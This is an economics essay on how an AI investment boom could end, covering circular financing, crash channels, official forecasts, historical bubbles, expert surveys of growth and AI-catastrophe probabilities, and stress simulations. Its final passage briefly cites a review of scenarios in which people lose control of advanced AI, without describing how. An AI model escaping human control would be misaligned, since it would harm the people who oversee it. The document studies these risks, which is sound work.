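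The table also shows how the boom could stop adding to growth without a crash. US investment rises by 0.7 per cent of GDP between 2026 and 2027, which adds to growth, but by only 0.3 per cent of GDP the following year. If it then stayed at 2.8 per cent of GDP, companies would still be building at a record pace, but their spending would add almost nothing to growth.

Much of the money spent on American data centres also leaves the country. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of that pays for imported equipment, American GDP rises by only $30. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

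If Furman is right, the United States could lose everything the boom has added and be only slightly poorer. A recession would be severe only if the trouble spread to people and companies that have little to do with AI.

### When companies finance their own customers

Some of the spending on AI is circular. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of an AI developer's shares. The developer uses the money to rent computing power from a data-centre company, which borrows another $10 billion against the rental contract and spends all $20 billion on the chipmaker's chips.

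The chipmaker now reports $20 billion in sales. If the chips cost $6 billion to make, it also reports a $14 billion profit, because accountants treat the shares it bought as an asset, not a cost. If investors value the chipmaker at 25 times its yearly profit, these sales support $350 billion of its market value. All the money for them came from the chipmaker itself and a lender, and none came from ordinary customers.

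If the developer finds enough customers, everybody gets paid. If it doesn't, it stops renting computers, and the data-centre company cannot repay its loan. The chipmaker loses its sales and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time. Spreading money across all three companies would therefore do little to protect an investor, because all three investments depend on the developer finding customers.

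Suppliers often finance their customers, as car makers do when they lend people money to buy cars, and this is not a problem in itself. But the American telephone equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telecoms companies in the late 1990s, and when many of them went bankrupt, it lost both the loans and the orders. The risk depends on how much money comes from customers outside the circle of suppliers and the companies they finance.

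Outsiders find this hard to judge for AI companies. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, describes the links between AI and the financial system as increasingly complex and often opaque. 东方财富网's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期 同时警告AI循环融资或将考验经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese report on the OECD's December forecasts, adds that insurance against a default by the big American AI companies has become more expensive relative to insurance on other borrowers with good credit ratings. Lenders have evidently noticed the risk, though higher premiums don't mean that a default is near.

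### From share prices to jobs

A crash first makes shareholders poorer, so they spend less. Economists often estimate that Americans cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, or roughly 1 per cent of US GDP. Josh Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, says the AI boom has supported growth mainly through this wealth effect and through investment in buildings and equipment. He thinks both could reverse quickly.

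Investment falls because a company with a lower share price finds it harder to raise money. It may postpone a data centre or abandon it half-built, and its suppliers lose orders. 冯 (Feng, 2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, a Chinese business press account of the OECD's analysis, notes that these cuts would also leave less computing power for developing and using AI in later years. A crash could therefore delay transformative AI and its dangers.

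Falling investment would hurt some countries far more than others. The OECD points out that a few large companies, most of them American, do most of the investing. It says their demand has raised the profits of a small number of producers and the incomes of countries that export AI equipment. If these companies invested less, part of the cut would fall on imports instead of US output, and the exporting countries would bear much of that loss.

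Falling prices can bankrupt companies that borrowed to buy assets. According to the OECD, the computing power that a dollar buys in advanced AI chips has been growing 49 per cent a year. Suppose a data-centre company buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of borrowed money and repays $1.5 billion a year. After two years it still owes $5 billion, but a buyer could get the same computing power from new chips for about $4.5 billion. The old chips are now worth less than the company owes, even though they still work and it has made every payment on time.

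When buyers cannot get enough new chips, old ones can sell for more than this sum implies. A crash would probably end the shortage, and the old chips would lose value just when lenders needed to sell them.

Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies and disclose less than banks do. Banks also lend to these funds. Scarpetta worries that if AI does not produce the expected returns, companies will struggle to replace old loans with new ones, and their defaults will cause losses first for investors who have borrowed heavily, then for private credit funds and banks. A bank that has lost money on data centres has less to lend to a bakery or a builder. If those businesses cut staff, people who own no shares and have never used AI can lose their jobs.

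Bivens doubts that risky finance in AI will cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet", and recommends the usual response to a recession, which is more government spending and lower interest rates. He is probably right that this would work in ordinary circumstances. But in December 2026 the OECD expected major central banks to keep raising rates, because a conflict in the Middle East had made energy expensive and pushed up inflation. It also warned that high debts and rising borrowing costs had left governments less able to help. A crash in those conditions would be harder to contain than the same crash with low inflation.

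### What the official forecasters expect

None of the main official forecasters considers a crash the most likely outcome. In December the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9 to 3.2 per cent, partly because of AI investment, and predicted 3.3 per cent for each of the next two years. It also modelled a worse case, as have several private forecasters using different assumptions.

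| Scenario | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall further and investors demand higher returns for risk | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, borrowing costs rise for riskier companies and data-centre investment pauses | World GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, and US growth close to zero |
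| Fitch, September 2026 | Shares fall sharply and companies cut back AI investment | A possible US recession, with world growth below 1% in 2027 |

The OECD's figures, reported in Век's *ОЭСР предупредила о финансовых рисках бума искусственного интеллекта* (2026), imply that the world economy would still grow by 2.6 per cent in 2027 and 2.7 per cent in 2028, and would end up about 1.3 per cent smaller than in the main forecast. Part of that loss comes from expensive energy, so a fall in AI shares alone would do less damage.

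Feng quotes Ana Galvao of Bloomberg, whose scenario is closer to a pure AI crash. Galvao puts the first-year loss at about $1.6 trillion worldwide and says it could be larger if banks stopped working normally. By a common rule of thumb, US unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for each 1 per cent of lost output. If growth were zero instead of the 2.4 per cent the OECD expects for 2027, roughly two million more Americans would be out of work.

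The credit-rating agency Fitch has the gloomiest scenario of the three, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026). World growth below 1 per cent would make that year one of the worst since the Second World War. But all these scenarios are far milder than the falls of at least 10 per cent that Barro and Ursúa counted as crises.

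The scenarios differ mainly in how far the trouble spreads. Furman estimates that the boom has added 0.6 per cent to US GDP, which is too little for its end alone to stop the US economy growing. Growth stops in Bloomberg's scenario because nervous firms also delay projects and lenders charge companies outside AI more. Whether firms and lenders would react this way depends largely on how much of the AI debt goes bad, which none of these forecasters can know in advance.

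The IMF has voiced similar concerns for more than a year. In October 2025, it raised its forecast for US growth while noting "echoes" of the late-1990s internet boom (Rugaber, *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’*, 2025). At its October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, it warned again of an AI-driven correction (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026). In its latest outlook, the IMF also finds a widening gap between the economies that gain from AI and those with little exposure to it.

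These warnings are a poor guide to timing. In December 2025 the OECD (2025) listed high valuations of AI investments among the main weaknesses of the world economy and expected growth of 3.2 per cent for that year. Growth was 3.4 per cent, and the boom continued through 2026, so anyone who had sold their shares at the first warning would have missed it. But a year without a crash does not show that the warning was wrong, because a longer boom can also leave more debt behind.

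*Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty* (2026) is a July survey of financial-industry economists by SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms. The economists named AI investment most often as a possible source of better-than-expected growth, and a correction in that investment as the largest single danger. Half said their outlook had weakened during the year, but their typical growth forecast for 2026 stayed at 2.2 per cent.

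An AI accident could also set off financial trouble. The OECD estimates that one severe failure, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion, a small fraction of the loss in Bloomberg's scenario. The damage could be greater if the failure frightened customers into withdrawing their money from banks, as some have done after ordinary cyberattacks, but the OECD says it is too early to tell whether AI incidents would have that effect.

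### Citrini's scenario

The best-known story of a crash caused by successful AI is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment newsletter Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published in February 2026. It is an imaginary report written in June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

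The scenario starts when companies replace office workers with AI agents. Profits rise at first, and the companies spend some of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies sell less and cut their own costs by replacing more workers. AI agents also shop on people's behalf and always find the cheapest offer, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habits or on fees, such as food delivery apps and payment cards. Output keeps rising in the official statistics, but little of the income reaches ordinary households. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP".

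The slump then spreads through credit. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would renew their subscriptions every year. Customers can now have AI write the software instead, so the companies default, and life insurers that invested in the loans lose money. The trouble then spreads to mortgages, because borrowers had good jobs and excellent credit records when they bought their homes, but those jobs no longer exist.

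On 23 February, the first trading day after publication, shares in several companies named in the scenario fell sharply, including American Express and the delivery company DoorDash. The S&P 500 lost about 1 per cent. Many investors already feared that AI worked too well. They were also reacting to news about US tariffs that day, so nobody can say how much of the fall Citrini's scenario caused.

Many economists thought the story did not make sense. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income, so if workers receive less, owners must receive more. If workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners 50 per cent, moving $10 from workers to owners cuts consumption by only $4. The economy shrinks only if nobody invests that $4 and neither the government nor the central bank offsets the lost spending. The economics writer Noah Smith complained that Citrini had not set out a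 model of the economy in which its story would happen.

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were rising, although engineers were supposedly among the first people AI would replace. He also argued that companies would need far more computing power to replace office workers on such a scale, which would make computing power more expensive. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would stop replacing people.

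These objections are strong against a slump that feeds on itself without limit, but weaker against a short one. Governments can take many months to agree on new spending, and owners may hold on to their money when the future looks frightening. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has even higher unemployment than Citrini's, but output still rises because their model leaves out falling demand and financial crises. Citrini makes both central and says little about what would offset them.

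The financial part of Citrini's story is more convincing than the macroeconomic part. Lenders assume that software customers will renew and that well-paid borrowers will keep their jobs. Both assumptions could fail at once, for the same reason, even if the economy were growing.

So far there is little sign that the spiral has begun. In December 2026 the OECD found no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment. Eastmoney reported that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, a much worse figure than forecasters had expected. But in a workforce of more than 150 million, one month's change of that size is far too small to be evidence of AI's effect on employment.

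### Railways, fibre and debt

Earlier technology booms ruined many investors but left useful things behind. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built many of the lines that Parliament had approved. Investors had often bought shares for a small deposit, and they still owed the rest after prices fell. The finished lines carried passengers and coal for generations.

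The American railway boom did more damage. Railway companies had sold enormous quantities of bonds, which they had to repay whether or not the trains made money. In September 1873, Jay Cooke's bank failed after it could not sell enough of the Northern Pacific Railway's bonds. Other banks followed, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and dozens of railways went bankrupt. The recession that followed lasted more than five years by the usual dating.

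The internet boom of the late 1990s falls somewhere in between. Most of the new internet companies had raised money by selling shares, so when they failed, shareholders lost their investments but few lenders went unpaid. Telecoms companies had borrowed much more to lay fibre-optic cable, and some of them, such as WorldCom, collapsed. Pension funds and other bondholders bore many of the losses on that debt, and the banks survived. Much of the cable lay unused for years and later carried cheap internet traffic for companies that had not paid to lay it.

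Borrowing can turn a fall in asset values into bankruptcies and bank failures. For example, two companies each own $100 of equipment, and its value falls to $60. The first company's owners paid for everything themselves, so they lose $40 and the business carries on. The second company borrowed $80, so it goes bankrupt and its lender loses $20. If that lender is a bank with only $20 of its own capital, the bank fails too.

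Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found the same pattern in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), a study of 17 countries over about 140 years. When share or house prices collapsed after a boom in lending, the recession was deeper and the recovery slower. The damage was especially severe when house prices collapsed. That fits the contrast between the mild recession of 2001 and the far worse one of 2008, when the losses were on mortgages, many of them held by banks.

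An AI crash would leave behind less equipment of lasting value than the railway crash did. Track and cable can last for decades, whereas an AI chip can lose half its value in two years. The buildings, power lines and knowledge of how to build the models would last. Cheap second-hand computing power might also help new companies for a while, as cheap fibre did after 2001.

The richest technology companies can pay for much of their construction with profits from older businesses and could survive a large loss, unlike smaller companies that rent out data centres financed with debt. At the end of 2026, those profits still made a crash more likely to resemble the dot-com crash of 2001 than the financial crisis of 2008, but the OECD reported that the industry was relying more and more on debt.

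## What surveys of forecasters say

Many official and private forecasters predict US growth for the next five years, but few look as far as the late 2040s. Some recent surveys of experts do, and one also asks about catastrophes up to 2100. Experts asked how badly economic growth could go typically answer stagnation. That is consistent with the typical expert's answer about catastrophe, which is a small but real chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

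### The groups and the scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest studied AI policy, mostly at American think tanks. The survey took about eight hours, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

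| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Nearly all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Quick improvements to solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels |
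| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Each person gave a median growth forecast for every scenario. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario and for the future they actually expected.

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. That wave included 231 experts, 54 of them economists. The typical LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. The two surveys recruited different people, and LEAP members answered after several more months of AI progress, which may also have affected their estimates.

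### The low end of the growth forecasts

The table gives each group's typical 10th-percentile forecast for annual US growth in the late 2040s, and the probability that the economy will be smaller at the end of those five years than at the start.

| Group | 10th percentile, overall | 10th percentile, rapid AI progress | Chance of negative growth, overall | Chance of negative growth, rapid AI progress |
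|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.4% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| General public | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

If the economy grew by 0.4 per cent a year, it would be 2 per cent larger after five years, compared with 13 per cent at the 2.5 per cent rate that economists typically expect. That would be slower than Japan's average growth in the two decades after 1990, and after allowing for population growth, Americans might be no richer. This would be stagnation rather than catastrophic regression. A quarter of the economists put their 10th percentile for annual growth at minus 0.5 per cent or lower.

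Assuming rapid AI progress raises the low end of the growth forecasts for every group except superforecasters. Economists seem to think that capable AI would do more to prevent very slow growth than to cause it, at least among outcomes with a one-in-ten chance. Part of the difference may come from the question itself. A war or financial crisis that stopped the building of data centres would make rapid AI progress by 2030 unlikely, so forecasters who assume rapid progress have already ruled out some bad outcomes.

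Karger and colleagues calculated the chance of negative growth by fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each person's three percentiles and then averaging the curves. This works reasonably well near the middle of the range but badly at the extremes. The typical economist's percentiles for the late 2040s are 0.4, 2.5 and 5.0 per cent, which fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points and imply about an 8 per cent chance of negative growth. But US GDP shrank by roughly 4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1934, and the same curve implies a one-in-7,000 chance of a repeat. Few economists would consider something that happened within the past century that unlikely. The 7.2 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of the chance of negative growth over a half-decade, but the curves behind it contain almost no information about the chance of collapse.

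### The reasons people gave

AI policy professionals mentioned an AI investment bubble more often than any other group did. Superforecasters relied mainly on historical growth rates. Economists wrote most often about productivity, past trends and slow adoption, but extreme outcomes under rapid progress were also among their common themes, and one of them imagined a war that destroyed most of civilisation. (An AI system tagged the themes after people had checked its list, so the counts are approximate.)

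In this survey, fear of stagnation and fear of catastrophe tended to come from different people, with different ideas of how powerful AI will be. People who expected low growth mentioned the extreme dangers of rapid AI progress less often than people who expected high growth, and wrote more about politics and the wider economy. One superforecaster who expected 1.8 per cent growth up to 2030 listed corruption, weaker consumer confidence and lower immigration, and thought that a collapse in data-centre spending would probably mean at least one bad year. The people who feared catastrophe often expected AI to make the economy boom first.

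Some explanations combine the two. An economist whose 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s was minus 2 per cent under rapid progress described a society that could not adapt fast enough. In that scenario, the gains from AI went to a few people, nobody redistributed them, and consumer spending collapsed. Another economist, who expected only 1.5 per cent growth up to 2030, also thought greater inequality would hold back demand, but gradually and without an upheaval.

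One superforecaster entered minus 100 per cent, the code for an end to human economic activity, as the 10th percentile for 2050. This person saw more than a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by then, and a 40 per cent chance of human extinction if it arrived. Together these imply a chance of extinction above 20 per cent, which puts the 10th percentile at extinction. The same person expected growth of 3.84 per cent a year up to 2030.

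Karger and colleagues split the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into three parts. About 84 per cent was individual uncertainty, meaning that each economist considered a wide range of growth rates possible. Another 16.1 per cent came from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. So economists who agreed about AI progress would still disagree about growth nearly as much as they do now.

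The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that the dispute was mainly about AI. The survey is good evidence against his view as it applies to economists, but weaker evidence about the wider debate. Its rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that just meets the description and another may picture far more capable AI. The calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The sample also included few people who expect growth of 30 per cent a year.

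### The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included direct questions about catastrophe. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

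| AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk about twelve times as high up to 2030 and five times as high over the longer periods. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

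The experts' overall estimate for 2050 must lie between 1 and 5 per cent. As a rough guide, suppose that slow progress has a 25 per cent chance, moderate progress 55 per cent and rapid progress 20 per cent, which is close to what LEAP's experts said in February. The overall risk by 2050 is then 1.8 per cent if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 4 per cent if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

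Experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median was 15 per cent by 2100, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent and the risk from AI was 2 per cent, which implies a total of about 7 per cent. All other causes therefore account for about 5 per cent in either case, although these figures are approximate because they combine the medians of different answers. Experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from natural pandemics or ordinary wars, even though AI could help with vaccines. Some respondents also thought that AI would soon be so involved in everything that hardly any catastrophe could happen without it.

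Forecasters think much smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If such an event does happen, experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by 62 per cent gives overall chances of about 16 and 31 per cent. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

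Forecasters disagreed about whether early disasters would prevent a later catastrophe. Some expected a serious accident to frighten governments into imposing safeguards long before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. Governments are clearly willing to intervene, but one such intervention falls far short of rules that could stop a catastrophe.

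Experts consider the loss of democratic institutions more likely than mass death. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The other eight include the United States, India, Japan and Germany. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of those eight will be classed as authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three will. Respondents who gave higher numbers pointed to AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression. Even two such losses would be a serious regression for hundreds of millions of people, though they might not show up in GDP.

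Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how the word is defined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching this level within five years.

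The MIT panel's figure sounds far more alarming than LEAP's 1 per cent by 2030 under rapid progress, but the two groups could agree completely about the future, because the MIT panel's threshold of $100 billion is much lower. That is about a third of 1 per cent of US GDP, and Hurricane Katrina cost more in 2005. Ordinary fraud could come close. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

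### Why a small chance of disaster hardly changes a growth forecast

A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe can fit comfortably below a 10th percentile of 1 per cent growth. Suppose that without a catastrophe, growth in the late 2040s follows a bell curve with an average of 3.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points. Its 10th percentile is 0.9 per cent, close to the typical economist's answer for rapid progress. Now add a chance $p$ of a catastrophe that halves the economy in five years, which means growth of about minus 13 per cent a year. For any growth rate $x$ above that level, the chance of doing worse than $x$ is

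$$F(x) = p + (1-p)\,N(x)$$

where $N(x)$ is the chance of falling below $x$ on the bell curve. The new 10th percentile is the value of $x$ that makes $F(x)$ equal to 0.10. As long as $p$ is below 0.10, this means

$$N(x) = \frac{0.10 - p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.05, the catastrophe makes up the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The new 10th percentile is the 5.3rd percentile of the original curve, a growth rate of 0.3 per cent.

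| Chance of catastrophe in the five years | 10th percentile | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 9% | −1.1% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 11% | −13% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

The 1 per cent row is the closest match to LEAP's estimate for 2050 under rapid progress. Experts gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, but the growth question covered only the last five years of that period. If the risk is spread evenly, about 1 percentage point of it falls in those years. The 10th percentile then drops by only a tenth of a point, much less than forecasters differ from one another.

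A catastrophe could also have little effect on US growth. The survey's definition covers the whole world, and a famine that killed a billion people in Asia might weaken the American economy without causing it to collapse.

LEAP provides a partial check, because its members answered both kinds of question within four months. In February, the median expert's 10th-percentile forecast for US growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress was 2.0 per cent. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario. The two answers are consistent and do not reflect a change of view.

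A small chance of catastrophe changes average growth far more than the 10th percentile, because the average depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. A 5 per cent chance of extinction, counted as growth of minus 100 per cent, would lower the average from 3.5 to minus 1.7 per cent, while the 10th percentile would still be 0.3 per cent. Growth surveys usually report medians and percentiles because a few extreme answers can distort an average, but for the same reason they provide little information about the worst outcomes.

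### Growth, work and life satisfaction

Many people can end up badly off even when growth is strong. Under rapid AI progress, economists in the main survey expected the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI and the rest to demographic change and other trends. On average, the economists gave about a one-in-seven chance that the share will be below 45 per cent. The economists who expected the fastest growth were the most pessimistic about work. Those who forecast growth of at least 5 per cent a year up to 2030 under rapid progress typically put the 2050 share at 46.6 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the others.

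LEAP's tenth wave, run from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than twice their recent rate. That is above the 3.5 per cent that economists in the main survey forecast for the United States. The difference is probably due more to who answered than to the question, since economists made up less than a quarter of LEAP's experts in February, and the AI experts in the main survey forecast 5.3 per cent.

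Poorer countries may gain less. Experts expect emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6 per cent a year in 2050 even under rapid AI progress, roughly as fast as they did in the 2000s. Many countries have become richer by moving workers from farms into factories that export to rich countries. Some respondents thought robots could bring those factories back to rich countries and close off this route. If they are right, AI could bring a boom to the United States and a kind of stagnation to countries that were relying on new garment factories for growth.

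Experts also expect rapid progress to raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, ten years more than under slow progress. But most median forecasts of average life satisfaction worldwide in 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10, however fast AI progresses, compared with 5.44 today. Respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had hardly changed the global average. Some also expected the new wealth to reach too few people, or thought that AI could leave people without a sense of purpose.

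Forecasters may be right that the average is very stable, but this makes it a poor measure of disaster. It covers only people who are alive to answer, and if it barely changed during a pandemic that killed millions, it could miss a great deal of future suffering.

### How far to trust the answers

The samples are small and unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 per cent completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which lowered the median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent. The economists' overall 10th percentile of 0.4 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from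 zero to 1.0, so its difference from the other groups' figures could easily be due to chance.

The questionnaire may have pulled people towards ordinary answers. It showed a chart of past growth beside the growth question, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have relied on it too heavily. It also showed respondents how an earlier panel had divided its probabilities among the AI scenarios. Afterwards, the researchers contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent or extreme and invited them to reconsider. The final growth forecasts were usually slightly more cautious, and the forecasts of how many people will work or look for work slightly more extreme.

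Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how researchers ask for them. The 0.08 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress is one in 1,250, and few people have a feel for how that differs from one in 10,000. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's typical estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from about 5 per cent to less than one in a million when the researchers asked for odds and listed the odds of other rare events. The format of the question probably affects experts less, but nobody has shown that it has no effect on them.

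Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe by 2050 a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, an observer who had thought them equally credible should favour the second by only about 51 to 49, because the first had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and earned money for persuasive explanations. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent.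 The two groups' forecasts had hardly converged after months of debate.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Forecasters may therefore still give rapid progress too little weight. But those who had been more accurate in the short run were no more or less worried about long-run catastrophe than the rest, so short-run accuracy does not show whose estimates of that risk are more reliable.

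The institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes eight weeks of reading and discussion among 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. At the end, the worried group still gave a typical probability of 20 per cent to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1 per cent. Neither group had simply misunderstood the other's arguments. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the worried group said 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent, so much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

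## Simulations, scenario exercises and market prices

Surveys depend on people's ability to quantify events that have never happened. Three other methods don't require such estimates. Economists can simulate a shock in a model of the economy, experts can write detailed scenarios of the future, and anyone can use market prices to infer what investors expect.

### Running a shock through a model

In a macroeconomic stress simulation, an economist assumes that something goes wrong, such as a fall in share prices, and uses equations based on past data to work out how households, firms and central banks would react. The OECD's worse case for 2027 and 2028 was one such simulation.

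A miniature version needs only one equation:

$$\Delta Y = \frac{c\,\Delta W + \Delta I}{1-m}$$

Here $\Delta Y$ is the fall in GDP, $\Delta W$ the fall in shareholders' wealth and $\Delta I$ the cut in investment. Shareholders cut their yearly spending by a fraction $c$ of what they lose, and each dollar of income that other people lose as a result reduces spending by a further $m$ dollars.

Suppose GDP is 100, shares are worth 200 and prices fall by a fifth. Shareholders lose 40 and, if $c$ is 0.03, spend 1.2 less. Suppose firms also cut investment by 0.8, so the initial fall in spending is 2.0. If $m$ is 0.4, GDP falls by 2.0 divided by 0.6, or about 3.3. Cutting interest rates might recover 1.3 of that, leaving a loss of 2 per cent.

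Professional models have hundreds of equations and link countries through trade. In *The economic impact of AI*, Oxford Economics varies how fast firms adopt AI, how much productivity rises and how well labour markets adjust, then calculates the results for every country in its global model. In the "Disruption" scenario, productivity gains are similar to those in the most optimistic scenario, but rigid labour markets turn them into lasting unemployment. In "Disappointment", adoption and productivity fall short of the expectations already built into share prices.

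These models are much less useful for a collapse. If share prices fell to zero in the miniature version, and firms cut investment in proportion, GDP would drop by about 17 per cent. But all shares become worthless only if nearly every company is ruined or nobody enforces the owners' rights, and a country in that state would have lost far more output than that. The equation underestimates the loss because its numbers come from years when courts enforced contracts and banks operated normally.

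The equations in official simulations don't describe events such as a parliament ceasing to meet or an army seizing a port. Economists can add a war by hand, perhaps as a higher oil price or a loss of factories, but they have to choose the size of the damage themselves. The mild results of these simulations are therefore not evidence that severe outcomes are improbable.

### Pricing one disaster at a time

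Another approach starts with a particular disaster and adds up the damage. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on advanced AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of it. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the damage.

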